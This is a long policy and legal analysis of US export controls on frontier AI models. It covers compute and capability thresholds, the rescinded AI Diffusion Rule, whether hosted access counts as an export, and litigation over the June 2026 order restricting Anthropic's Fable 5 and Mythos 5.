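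### Coordination with other countries

A control lasts longer if other countries with comparable technology adopt it too. The main forum for this is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996, whose members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items. It works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. China is not a member. Each state writes the agreed entries into its own law and decides which sales to license. In CoCom, the group's Western predecessor during the Cold War, members could veto each other's sales.

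The Wassenaar Arrangement has been slow to control cyber tools. In 2013 its members agreed to control certain software for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording would also restrict how they share vulnerabilities. The members revised the wording in 2017, and the United States adopted its version in 2021. That was eight years after the original agreement, long enough for AI developers to replace their models many times.

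States can avoid the consensus rule by adopting matching controls on their own. In September 2024 BIS placed controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment and created a license exception for countries with equivalent rules. The same method could work for model weights, because few countries have a leading developer. Partners would still have to agree on how to treat hosted access. Hamamoto reads Japan's rules to mean that a company provides a controlled program once a foreign customer can use it on a server, even without downloading it. That point is still disputed in the United States.

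Even allied agreement might not be enough. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for today, questions whether American and allied influence over the chip supply chain is as effective against China as advocates claim. China is already a major supplier of AI models, though not of advanced chips.

China has restricted exports of some AI techniques since 2020, when it added personalized recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of restricted technologies. That gave the government a say over any sale of TikTok. China has not used such powers to stop companies from publishing model weights. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security. In July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. If Beijing did restrict publication, foreign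 users would have fewer substitutes for American models, and American controls would become more effective.

A rule aimed at every foreigner makes cooperation harder. Read literally, the June order required a license even for British government testers, who had helped examine Fable's safeguards before launch. It treated an allied bank and a Chinese military laboratory the same. A partner that has lost access to a model without notice has reason to keep an alternative ready, and the cheapest alternatives are often Chinese. Fortune reported that in mid-July the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, all came from Chinese companies. Price could explain most of that, so the ranking is weak evidence of the order's effect, but it shows that switching is easy.

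### The case for controls and the case against them

Supporters mostly claim that controls delay rivals. The FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that well-chosen controls raise China's costs, slow its training and use of frontier AI, and give the United States time to expand allied supply. Kimi K3's results on exploits support a version of this argument for models, since they suggest that the American lead is larger in the most dangerous abilities than in everyday ones. There is also reason to be cautious about publication, because a government can lift an unnecessary control on unpublished weights at any time but cannot recall weights once they are published.

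Opponents doubt that denying access works for something so easy to copy or replace. Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can capture most of the economic gains from AI by keeping its best models from rivals. Another in Just Security accepts that controls may buy time and protect sensitive military technology, but says they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

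The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a delay of several months can be worth a great deal to people repairing software and almost nothing to a country hoping to stay ahead for a decade. The case is strongest for protecting unpublished weights and for denying hosted access to identified military users. It is weakest for a general ban on foreign customers, which costs the most and loses its purpose when a rival publishes a comparable model. If officials state which ability worries them, they can also say what would end the control, such as an uncontrolled model matching the controlled model's score on the same exploit test. Lutnick's letter of June 12 set no such condition and applied until further notice.

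## Setting the threshold for a controlled model

An export control on AI models needs a way to separate the controlled models from the rest. A manufacturer can find out whether a milling machine needs an export license by measuring how precisely it returns to the same point. For an AI model, the threshold could be the amount of computation used to train it, its performance on tests of dangerous abilities, or the size of the company that developed it. Officials can also control a model by name instead of applying a general rule.

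The US government has turned to three of these in under two years. BIS set a computation threshold in January 2025. President Trump ordered agencies to develop a test-based one on June 2, 2026, and ten days later Commerce named two Anthropic models in a letter.

With a useful threshold, a developer can tell in advance whether it needs a license, and officials can check the answer. The threshold should also be hard to evade and still make sense a year or two later.

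### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The most detailed attempt at a general rule is BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created control number 4E091 for the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication).

BIS treated training computation as a rough proxy for what a model can do. It cited research showing that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computation tend to perform better. Developers also set a computation budget before training, so they would know early whether a model would exceed the threshold. BIS chose 10^26 because models trained with less computation were already stored around the world and foreign sources offered comparable ones, while government experts expected the next generation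 of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. It conceded that better measures might emerge and promised to consider them.

The rule required a license to send controlled weights anywhere in the world. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for companies headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners. The partners were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

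A license exception let companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country receive weights without a license. It extended to their sites in most other countries, but not in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American company could keep its weights in a Brazilian data center, while a Brazilian company would need a license that BIS expected to refuse. BIS also waived the deemed export requirement for these companies' permanent employees, so an American laboratory's foreign engineers could keep working with the weights.

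The exception came with security conditions, which BIS would have applied from January 2026:

- The data center had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could have no windows.
- The weights had to sit on devices that no other organization used. The company had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to them.
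- The company had to vet its staff. Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country could not have unescorted access.

The limit on data speed was strict. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company had to restrict access to a narrow, carefully secured interface. For weights that take up one terabyte, this rule applied to any interface that could send more than about 63 kilobytes a second, which is much slower than a typical home internet connection.

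BIS extended the control to weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR. It also told cloud companies to be wary of training such a model for a customer headquartered outside the partner group, because the customer might export the weights. But it placed no new restrictions on hosted access, so that people around the world could keep using the best models.

### Open-weight and further-trained models

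BIS excluded published weights. It knew of no open-weight model above the 10^26 threshold, and it judged that the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the time being.

Developers often train open-weight models further, and BIS allowed for this. The new weights stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. In its explanation of the rule, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25. For a large model, the difference is about two trillion tokens of extra training, so a developer relying on the explanation could have applied for a license it did not need.

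BIS also wanted the threshold to rise as open-weight models improved, since nobody has a reason to steal a closed model that is weaker than a free one. It excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model. This cutoff could not fall as methods improved.

This exclusion is flawed because it compares models by training computation instead of performance. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model that leads the field after only 5 × 10^25 operations, and explains how it did so. The exclusion then covers only models below 5 × 10^25, which the rule didn't control anyway. An American company with a weaker model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations would still need a license to export it. This scenario is fairly realistic, given Epoch AI's estimate that Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with less than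 a tenth of the training computation. BIS could have avoided the problem by comparing the models' test scores.

### How the rule ended

Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, as GAO reports in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

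The formal rescission took another eighteen months. It came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule mostly about chips. The interim rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It rescinded that rule's worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes." BIS did not name 4E091 in its summary of the rescission, but the entry was one of those changes, so it was almost certainly rescinded too.

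Commerce had therefore not yet formally withdrawn 4E091 when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. The entry did not apply to hosted access, so enforcing it would not have taken Fable away from foreign users.

### Counting a model's operations

BIS explained its method with a simplified model that has N parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Running one token through the model takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4N more. That makes 6N operations for each token, so for the whole training run:

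operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the training total. If a model uses 400 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion, or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold. The model would cross the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens, and the developer would then need a license or an exception.

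A model's abilities don't change in any particular way at the threshold, so a developer can avoid the control by stopping at 41 trillion tokens and lose very little. Officials can check the total against records of how many chips the developer used and for how long, but this gives only an estimate because chips rarely run at full speed. The estimate is accurate enough to classify a model far from the threshold, but not one just below it.

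### Why training computation is becoming a worse measure

The formula works best when nearly all of the computation goes into one long training run on existing text. That was the usual pattern when lawmakers first proposed such thresholds, with roughly 99% of computation spent on this first stage, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). By mid-2025, industry observers thought that later stages used 10 to 20%.

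Much of the change came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI used it to train o1, which came out in September 2024 and was much better than its rivals at mathematics and programming. The smaller o1-mini also beat many leading models in those fields, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A computation threshold at that level would therefore have missed a model with strong programming skills, which matter for cyberattacks.

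Reinforcement learning also makes the count ambiguous. The table uses the 400-billion-parameter model from above, with invented but plausible figures for later training. It also includes a 100-billion-parameter model trained partly on the larger model's outputs.

| Training | Operations counted | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, 40 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^25 | Below the line |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on 1 trillion tokens | 9.8 × 10^25 | Below the line |
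| The same, also counting 10 trillion tokens of attempts | 1.06 × 10^26 | Above the line |
| Small model, 20 trillion tokens, 10% from the large model | 1.2 × 10^25 | Below the line |
| Small model, 20 trillion tokens, 15% from the large model | 1.1 × 10^26 | Above the line |

In the reinforcement learning example, the model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from the best trillion. BIS's general definition covers every step of training, which suggests that the attempts count. But its special provision on generated data applies only when more than 10% of training uses such data, and here the share is about 2%, which suggests that they don't. A careful lawyer could defend either answer, and the answer determines whether the developer needs a license.

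The same provision was BIS's response to distillation. If more than 10% of the training uses unpublished data from another model, the developer must also count the computation used to generate the data. If that other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must count the computation used to train it too. This is why the small model's count jumps ninefold when the share rises from 10% to 15%. The provision could work when a company distills its own models, because it has the records. A company distilling a competitor's closed model usually doesn't know how much computation that model took, and one using false accounts is unlikely to report what it did.

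Ball and Ramakrishnan list further problems that 4E091 did not clearly settle. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or a developer tries a technique that brings no improvement, the developer would need to know whether to count the wasted computation. Models might also learn continuously while people use them, making it unclear when training ends. If a controlled model designs a more efficient successor, officials would have to decide whether the successor inherits its controlled status.

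Extra computation at run time is a more basic problem because the count excludes it. The large model needs about 800 billion operations per token, so writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering instead of 1,000 takes a hundred times as much computation, and it often produces a better answer. Users can also run many copies of a small model together on a difficult task. Whoever has the weights decides how much computation to use, so BIS cannot tell from the training records how well the model will eventually perform.

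A fixed threshold also catches a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that the governor vetoed, used the same figure of 10^26. Its sponsors later added a condition that training had cost at least $100 million. This would have excluded cheap models, but a cost condition makes it even easier for efficient developers to escape the rule.

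### Testing for dangerous abilities

A threshold based on tests comes closer to what officials worry about. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days from June 2, 2026, to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order sets up voluntary cooperation and does not authorize mandatory licensing, but BIS could use the same kind of threshold for an export control.

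A cyber test would have to show that a model gives attackers something they cannot already get from an uncontrolled one. In the British and American tests of Kimi K3, the best models achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the Chrome vulnerabilities, while K3 achieved it on none. A threshold of one in four would clearly separate the best models from K3, and any developer could understand it.

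The simulated attack on a corporate network is harder to turn into a threshold. K3 got only about halfway on average but finished the attack once in ten attempts, so whether it passes depends on whether the test requires a high average or a single success. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the model's reliability precisely, since one success is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who can try 44 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

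The result also depends on the tools and effort that testers allow. A model does better with software for running code and checking its own work, and often with more time to reason. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the token budget, much as the machine-tool entry specifies how to test five machines. Even then, a score measures only what the testers got the model to do. AISI's simulated attack cost so little to run that a criminal group could afford to spend much more. Someone may also write better tools a month after the test, which would make the model more dangerous without any change to its weights.

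Officials must also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards switched on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so their weights should get the same classification. Anyone who obtained those weights could try to remove the safeguards. For hosted access, testers should leave the safeguards on, because the user cannot switch them off.

Biology is harder to test. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS worried about models that would give non-experts protocols for producing a weapon and help them troubleshoot. Testers would have to compare what beginners achieve with the model against what similar beginners achieve without it, using harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, because high scores on a biology exam don't show that a model can provide this help. If the comparison includes laboratory work, it could take longer than the time between model releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan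 add that models can be dangerous in combination, because a capable agent with no sensitive biological knowledge could work with a weaker model that has it.

Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on its questions, and it protects any attack methods the tasks may reveal. But a developer cannot classify its own model against a secret threshold, as a machine-tool maker can with a published one. It has to ask the government and plan its launch around the reply. Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat similar models alike. That check would have been valuable in June, when Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide how much to disclose.

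BIS could reduce this drawback by publishing the abilities it tests, the test conditions and the passing score, while keeping the individual tasks secret. It could also release retired tasks for practice. An export control would need at least this much disclosure, because Congress asked in ECRA for a transparent and predictable system.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it, and the public currently depends on them for much of what it knows about these risks. This is a good reason not to rely on voluntary testing. It is less persuasive if every large developer has to submit its models to outside testers, since a developer would then gain nothing by not looking. They also warn that abilities are hard to measure during training. That matters less for an export license, which a developer needs only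 to send the finished weights abroad.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers, whatever the properties of their individual models. Their illustrative threshold would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A law could instead count only spending on computing.

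Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. An AI company might fail to vet an employee who sabotages its systems, or lose a secret training method to a foreign government, and a threshold for models would not address either failure.

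The approach is also practical because spending is easier for officials to understand than training methods, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Startups stay outside the rule, so a regulator with few technical staff can concentrate on a handful of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules for models and uses but make them less central.

Their proposal concerns AI safety regulation in general and fits export controls less well. An export license has to specify what may leave the country. If the control covers everything a large developer makes, it catches harmless models along with dangerous ones. The control also has to follow the weights after a sale. If a large American developer licenses a model to a small company, the small company could send it abroad without being covered, because it spends too little to meet the threshold.

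A spending threshold also depends on dangerous models being expensive, which distillation and better algorithms make less likely. These techniques weaken a computation threshold too. Companies could dispute which spending counts as AI research. They could also divide spending among affiliates, although a law could treat related companies as one.

Company size is much better suited to deciding who has to keep records, protect weights and submit models for testing, because a company can do all three before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous.

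### Naming a model

The June letter is the clearest example of controlling models by name. In *When AI Models Become Subject to Export Controls*, Hamamoto (2026) contrasts it with the general threshold in 4E091. Because the letter named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, nobody had to calculate anything to know that they needed a license, and officials could act within hours of deciding to.

Controlling a model by name gives no guidance about any other model. If Anthropic had trained Fable 5 a little further and launched it under a new number, Commerce would have had to show that the letter still applied or write another. Competitors could not tell from the names which ability would lead Commerce to send them a similar letter. Using names also makes it easy to treat companies unequally, because officials do not have to say whether another company's model meets the same description.

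### Combining the thresholds

| Threshold | Clarity | Ease of checking | Resistance to evasion | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Good for ordinary training, poor for generated data | Moderate, with access to records | Poor near the line | Within a few generations of models |
| Measured ability | Good if the conditions and score are public | Difficult, with many test runs | Fairly good if outsiders do the testing | Slowly for the ability, quickly for the test |
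| Developer size | Good | Easy from audited accounts | Poor against small, efficient developers | Slowly |
| Named model | Very good for that model | Easy | Poor against a new version | At the next launch |

Only a model's measured ability is closely connected to the harm, so it is the best basis for requiring a license. It is also the most expensive measure to check, and testers cannot examine every model. The cheaper measures can help them decide which models to test. A law could require large developers to submit their most capable models for testing, and use training computation to identify large projects at other companies. Officials could keep the power to control a model by name in an emergency, but only for a short time while they test it.

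Smaller developers would need a separate check, such as a public test that anyone can run, with a duty to report high scores. Some would ignore this requirement, as would most foreign developers. But the arrangement would handle the two large models from the calculation sensibly. If they came from a large developer, both would go to the testers, even though only one crosses 10^26. Only the model below 10^26 would need a license if it could reliably break into well-defended networks and the other could not.

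## Deciding which acts count as an export

A threshold determines which models need a license, but not which acts require one. A developer can send a model's weights abroad, let a foreign employee work with them, publish them, or keep them in the country and answer foreign users' prompts. US law clearly treats sending weights abroad as an export. It probably treats a foreign employee's work with them the same way, and it mostly does not control published weights. Lawyers disagree about whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export, and nearly everyone affected by the June order had been using the two models by sending prompts.

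### Sending weights abroad

The definition in BIS's *Export* (2016) covers any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner". That includes uploading model weights to a data center in Frankfurt or carrying them there on a drive. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself.

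Now that the Diffusion Rule is gone, a company can usually send model weights to a customer in an allied country without a license. It needs a license to send them to an embargoed destination, to a prohibited user, or for a prohibited use.

A company can also store weights abroad without exporting them. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the company encrypts it end-to-end to a federal standard and does not deliberately keep it in a country under a US arms embargo. It becomes an export when the company gives someone abroad the means to read it, such as a decryption key. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland, but running the model there is probably an export, because the servers have to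 decrypt the weights to use them.

### Letting a foreign employee handle them

The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, so whether it applies to a foreign engineer who is given model weights in San Francisco depends on how the weights are classified. Weights resemble object code because computers process them and people can't read them. But ECRA, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code (2021), defines technology to include information needed to use an item, and nobody can run or further train a model without its weights.

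Harvard Law Review concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. BIS seems to have thought so too. It gave weights a control number in the technology group and waived the deemed export requirement for laboratories' permanent employees, which it would not have needed to do if the requirement had never applied.

Working for an AI company does not by itself involve an export. An engineer who reads the training code has received a release as defined in BIS's *Release* (2016), but an accountant at the same company who never sees the code has not. The rule also does not cover some people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. BIS's *Deemed Exports* mentions "protected individuals", a legal category that includes refugees and people with asylum.

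Foreign staff can also learn controlled information from a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* warns that models in internal use may be more capable than the public versions and may not yet have the same safeguards. It recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use to let foreigners work near sensitive material. An AI laboratory's plan would include logs of internal conversations with the model, staff screening and regular audits. Such a plan is much less drastic than the June order, which required a license for Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a requirement could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

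### Publishing them

The EAR's exclusion for published material covers publicly available information that carries no restrictions on redistribution. Weights that anyone may download and share fit this description. Once they are public, a foreigner can download them without an export license, and the developer has no duty to ask who is downloading them. The exclusion is less certain to apply if the developer forbids users to redistribute the weights.

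Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might also have protected Fable 5 as widely circulated software. That argument looks weak because Anthropic let the public use Fable but never let anyone copy its weights, and using a program on someone else's server does not make the program public.

Other export rules treat publication more strictly. The State Department argued that posting technical files for firearms on the internet could be an export, and a company that published plans for 3D-printed guns challenged this. According to Midpage's summary of *Defense Distributed v. United States*, the judge accepted that the company was suffering irreparable harm but refused a preliminary injunction, because the company had not shown that it was likely to win and because the public interest favored the government. A rule that treated publishing weights as an export is therefore conceivable,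 though the First Amendment would be the main obstacle.

### Answering a foreign user's prompt

Suppose a programmer in Nairobi asks a model on a server in Virginia to find the error in a piece of code. The server runs the model and sends back a few paragraphs of text. The weights stay in Virginia, so nobody has shipped or transmitted the model out of the United States.

If the programmer is a Kenyan student in Boston, the government has to show a deemed export, which requires a release. The student sees no weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review cites BIS's explanation of its 2016 rule, which says that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. If the model counts as object code, the deemed export rule excludes it anyway.

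BIS also addressed cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which DeButts, an export lawyer, summarizes:

- In January 2009, in the opinion that put rented computing power outside the EAR, it also advised that the provider is not the exporter of whatever a customer creates and sends abroad.
- In January 2011 it advised that a provider's foreign technicians can maintain its servers without receiving a deemed export of the customers' data.
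- In November 2014 it advised that letting customers use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of the software. It therefore saw "no basis for a license requirement".

The 2014 opinion comes closest to hosted AI, and Latham & Watkins credit it with allowing the online software industry to grow without treating each customer interaction as a possible export. But BIS wrote all three opinions about particular facts, and none was about AI. Unlike a hosted spreadsheet, which calculates with the customer's own figures, a model can provide information that is new to the customer. The 2014 opinion is good authority that using a model is not an export of the model, but it does not settle whether a particular answer contains controlled information.

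Mayer Brown noted on June 30, 2026, that the opinions were still on BIS's website. The Diffusion Rule was consistent with them, since BIS chose not to restrict hosted access when it controlled model weights. In November 2026 BIS issued its interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, so the opinions may now be a less reliable guide for hardware.

The government could also point to the EAR's rules on "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. BIS requires authorization to hand over such information if the sender knows that this will lead to an unauthorized release, and under this rule a release of software includes object code. A chatbot login is a kind of password, but it opens a chat window and gives no access to the file of weights, so the rule fits an administrator's stolen password much better than a customer's account.

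### The two powers behind the June order

The two powers that Commerce cited in June apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so neither helps the government unless answering a prompt counts as one of these. Both powers also have other problems.

The interim-control power in section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code fits the form of the letter well, because it lets Commerce act "by informing a person that a license is required for export". But it covers only emerging and foundational technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. Officials must consider what other countries are developing, how controls would affect American development and whether controls would work, and they must allow time for public comment. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the letter, so the government cannot have put them through this process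 by name. To use this power, it would need an earlier finding about a broader class of technology that includes them.

Congress also barred Commerce from using section 4817 to control any technology that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) protects. IEEPA, the basis for most US sanctions, bars the president from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, Commerce could not use section 4817 to control them. The Harvard Law Review essay overlooks this when it describes the EAR as lacking such a limit, which is true of the EAR in general but not of section 4817.

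The military-intelligence rule has a different problem. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the agency require a license for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence in countries including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It defines the users narrowly, as intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of the armed services, such as Russia's GRU. Another section covers civilian spy agencies.

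Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using this rule against every foreigner. The government could reply that Chinese buyers use resellers and false identities, so an account in any country might belong to a Chinese buyer. This argument has some merit, but a reseller can also recruit Americans, whom the order did not restrict. And if a general possibility of diversion justified a worldwide ban, there would have been little point in listing countries.

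The choice of rule could also have hurt allies, because BIS reviews applications under that rule with a presumption of denial. A Canadian hospital applying to use Fable would have faced that presumption, which was intended for military intelligence agencies such as Russia's GRU.

Commerce has a better power to use when the customer is actually a foreign military intelligence service. ECRA also covers Americans' activities that relate to specific services of this kind, even if the Americans export nothing. BIS began using that authority in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). BIS could probably forbid an American company to run a model for the GRU without proving that the model's answers are exports. But this authority would not support cutting off programmers in Nairobi.

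### The case for calling access an export

ECRA gives the government some room to define "export" more broadly. Its definition begins with "includes", which usually introduces an incomplete list, while the EAR's definition begins with "means", which usually introduces a complete one. BIS could try to widen the EAR definition, but it has to follow the present one until it does. The EAR's definition of technology contains the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, well before AI models of this kind existed.

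A stronger argument is that access amounts to transfer, because a foreign laboratory can use distillation to get much of what a license requirement on weights would deny it. Harvard Law Review counters that programmers can reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet BIS does not treat giving someone object code as releasing the source code. The distillation argument also applies poorly to most of the people the June order affected. It might justify restricting a network of accounts that collects millions of answers, but it has little to do with someone who asks for help with one program.

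Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might be controlled technology. This avoids the question of whether anything was released, since the user receives the answer and a written exchange can count as a release. Just Security argues that existing law already covers such answers, because it defines technology by the content of the information, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

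The Law Reform Institute tested whether this is a practical problem. Working with an expert in the weapons rules, it asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data for at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result does not show that the information is correct.

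On this theory, the exporter is most likely the AI company, because it decides who can use the model and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company. The exclusion for published material would cover many of the model's answers, but not necessarily one that combines scattered facts into new instructions for a single user.

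If the theory is right, American AI companies may already be breaking the law by accident. An expert can take hours to determine whether an answer is controlled. Whether it needs a license also depends on who is asking. The same answer might not need one for a Canadian in Canada but might for a South African in the United States. No provider can make that judgment reliably for each reply. Just Security therefore recommends that officials concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and not expect perfect compliance.

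The theory does not justify the June order, because Commerce required a license for the models as a whole. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop, produce or use. Software for breaking into computers, which was already controlled, was an obvious candidate. Harvard Law Review adds that a ban on access covers answers the models have not yet produced, which looks like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

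Finally, the government argues that judges should defer to it on national security. The export attorney Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive, reasoning that officials should be able to stop a dangerous export first and settle the technical merits later. Courts often defer to officials on how dangerous something is, and Congress has limited judicial review of BIS. But the meaning of "export" is a question of law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to want new legislation before an agency licenses AI models, under a doctrine that requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

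Judges do not always accept the security rationale either. In August 2026 a federal judge in Anthropic's separate case against the Pentagon ruled that the company's designation as a supply-chain risk was illegal. She found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The case involved a different statute and strong evidence of retaliation, so it is only a loose guide to how a court would treat an export order.

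### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, did ask a court to decide. The company, whose Canadian teams lost access, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, to which Anthropic was not a party, it asked the federal court in Washington to set the order aside. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it also planned to seek a preliminary injunction, because a company can't regain competitive ground it loses during a suspension.

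MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets general rules for how federal agencies make decisions. Legion also argued that the models' outputs were protected informational materials.

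Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of the company's lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on Commerce's reading of "export". A future challenge could also end without a ruling, since Commerce can withdraw an order before a judge reaches the merits.

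### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has been considering, would settle much of the argument by adding remote access to the activities that ECRA lets the government control and license. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

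This wording does not require the user to be abroad, so it would cover a Kenyan student in Boston using a server in Virginia. It also includes access on a "negligent" basis, which might make a provider liable if it should have noticed a customer's false identity. The bill would not cover published weights, because they are not subject to the EAR, but it would cover the chips that run them.

The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote rules specifying the items, users and destinations. Its sponsors mainly had chips in mind, particularly Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centers outside China. The Senate version also mentions training models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A lawyer could argue that the bill was not meant for people who only ask a finished model questions, although the general definition seems wide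 enough to cover them.

The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. That bill was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee in March, and Mayer Brown still described the legislation as pending on June 30. If the Senate has not passed it when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

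Opponents of the June order treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked authority over hosted access. McCormick's statement that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote chip use supports their argument. The bill is useful evidence but doesn't settle the question, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

### Free speech and the encryption cases

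Even with clear authority from Congress, a license requirement must comply with the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and discuss it at conferences. In 1996, a federal district court agreed with him that source code could be protected speech.

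An appeals court upheld that result in 1999. It objected that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadlines and no prompt review by a judge. The court later withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. As Mark and Scher stress, *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

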